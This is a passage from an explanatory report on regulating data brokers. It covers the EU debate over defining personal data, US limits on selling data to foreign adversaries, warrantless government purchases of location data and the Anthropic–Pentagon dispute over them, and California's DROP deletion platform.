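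In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposed text appears in a document by a European dentists' association, CED (2026). Under the last sentence of the proposal, information would not become personal for an organization "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify someone.

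That sentence could greatly affect the trade in location data. An app company that cannot identify phone owners might sell their location data to a broker that can. Under the board's draft guidelines, the data can be personal for the app company too if such a sale is likely. The Commission's text would apparently weaken that rule, although the broker would still be handling personal data.

The Commission said its revised GDPR definition of personal data would reflect the *SRB* ruling, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). EU data protection regulators disagreed. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

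The member states sided with the regulators. On October 21, 2026, they agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition. Negotiations on the final text could not start until the European Parliament had agreed on its own position, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related privacy rules, according to the campaign group noyb's *Ranking*. The existing definition therefore still applied in early December 2026.

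### American limits on selling data

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, and its newest federal rules on brokers mainly restrict sales to foreign buyers. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (2024) bars brokers from providing Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. It covers data that someone could reasonably link to a person or device, so as linking becomes easier, the law may cover more files without names, much as the GDPR does.

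A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of bulk sensitive data to six countries, even if the seller has anonymized or encrypted the data. The six are the four countries above plus Cuba and Venezuela. The rule applies only above certain volumes, such as precise locations from more than 1,000 American devices or health data on more than 10,000 people. A broker selling to buyers in other foreign countries must also forbid them by contract to resell the data to the six.

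This approach suits a time when re-identification keeps getting easier, because removing the names from a file does not exempt it from the rule. But neither measure prevents a broker from selling an American's address to another American.

A third proposal would have restricted domestic sales. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many brokers like credit bureaus, which may share people's files only for purposes listed in law, such as deciding on a loan. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying such rules were not necessary or appropriate at that time.

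### Governments as buyers

Government agencies also buy data from brokers. Serrano cites an American Civil Liberties Union finding that agencies had sometimes bought commercial location data instead of getting a warrant to request it from phone companies.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's past locations from a phone company. Part of its reasoning resembles the argument for practical obscurity. Following a suspect for weeks was once so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, and phone records removed that limit. The ruling did not address data that agencies buy.

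Defenders of these purchases argue that the agency does not force anyone to hand over data, because the phone's owner agreed to share their location with an app and the broker sells to any willing customer. They say it would be odd to deny American investigators information that advertisers can buy. Critics reply that few app users knowingly agreed to let the police follow them, and that a warrant requirement means little if an agency can avoid it by buying the data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban many such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

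Language models strengthen the critics' case because they can help an agency interpret the location records it buys on millions of people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in February 2026 during a dispute with the Pentagon. He said the government could legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records, on a massive scale, into a picture of any person's life.

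Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond the law. It said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses were acceptable. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defense work.

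A promise to stay within the law would not have addressed Anthropic's concern, because buying the data was one of the practices it considered legal but dangerous. The Pentagon also had a reasonable point, because voters can remove a government but have no say over a supplier's terms of use.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

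These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, not whether agencies may use AI to analyze data they have bought. A win for Anthropic would not settle that question either, because an agency could use another company's model or run an open one itself.

### What deletion rights can do

Californians can now use a single request to ask hundreds of brokers to delete their data. The state's Delete Act created the platform for these requests, called DROP, which opened to consumers in January 2026. Brokers have had to process the requests since August 1. Mondaq's *Is your business a data broker* (2026) reports that four states have laws on data brokers, but only California has a deletion system covering every registered broker.

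*DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, explains how data brokers handle deletion requests. CalPrivacy converts each person's details into *hashes*, strings of characters that are always the same for the same input. The more than 600 registered brokers download the hashes, compare them with their records and delete any matching data within 45 days. Because even a small difference in spelling changes a hash, a broker may keep a record under an old e-mail address that the person forgot to list.

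A broker that deletes a person's data and later obtains it again must delete it again in the next cycle, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here*. Registered brokers also may not sell or share new personal information about anyone who has requested deletion. They can refuse a request where the law exempts the data, but must report how many requests they refused and on what grounds. Public records are exempt, so a homeowner's name stays in the property register.

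CalPrivacy's *Privacy momentum builds* (2026) reported more than 300,000 sign-ups for California's data deletion platform in June. The figure had passed 450,000 by about August, according to the law firm Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. That is only a little over 1% of Californians. People hiding from someone may be more likely to sign up, but the published figures do not show whether they are.

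Safar's *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?* reports that only about 30% of registered brokers had begun processing deletion requests by the regulator's August board meeting. This is weak evidence of noncompliance, because brokers had 45 days from August 1 to process the first batch. The penalty is $200 per person per day, so a broker that ignored 10,000 valid requests could owe $2 million for each day of delay. Independent audits do not begin until 2028, so until then the regulator has to find other ways to check whether brokers deleted the data.

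There is also a gap in the coverage of new brokers. A business does not have to register until the year after it starts trading in Californians' data, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. Until then, it might not receive any requests through the platform.

An attacker who wants one person's address needs only one broker that still has it. If 20 brokers have the address and each deletion request has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all 20 delete it is only 12%. Deletion would protect people better against someone who buys a single broker's file to search for thousands of people, because about 90% of those who asked for deletion would be missing from it.

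People who delete their data early may also avoid future leaks. VX-Underground, a group that collects malware, examined the National Public Data files in 2024 and reported that people who had used opt-out services were missing from them. The check was informal, but the result is consistent with the company having honored the requests.

Deletion requests cannot remove anyone from the copies of those files already circulating. For people in them, deletion mainly protects information that changes. If someone in the 2024 leak asks for deletion in 2026 and moves house in 2027, the leaked file gives the old address, and registered brokers may not sell the new one. But the person's birth date and Social Security number have not changed, so a fraudster can still use them.
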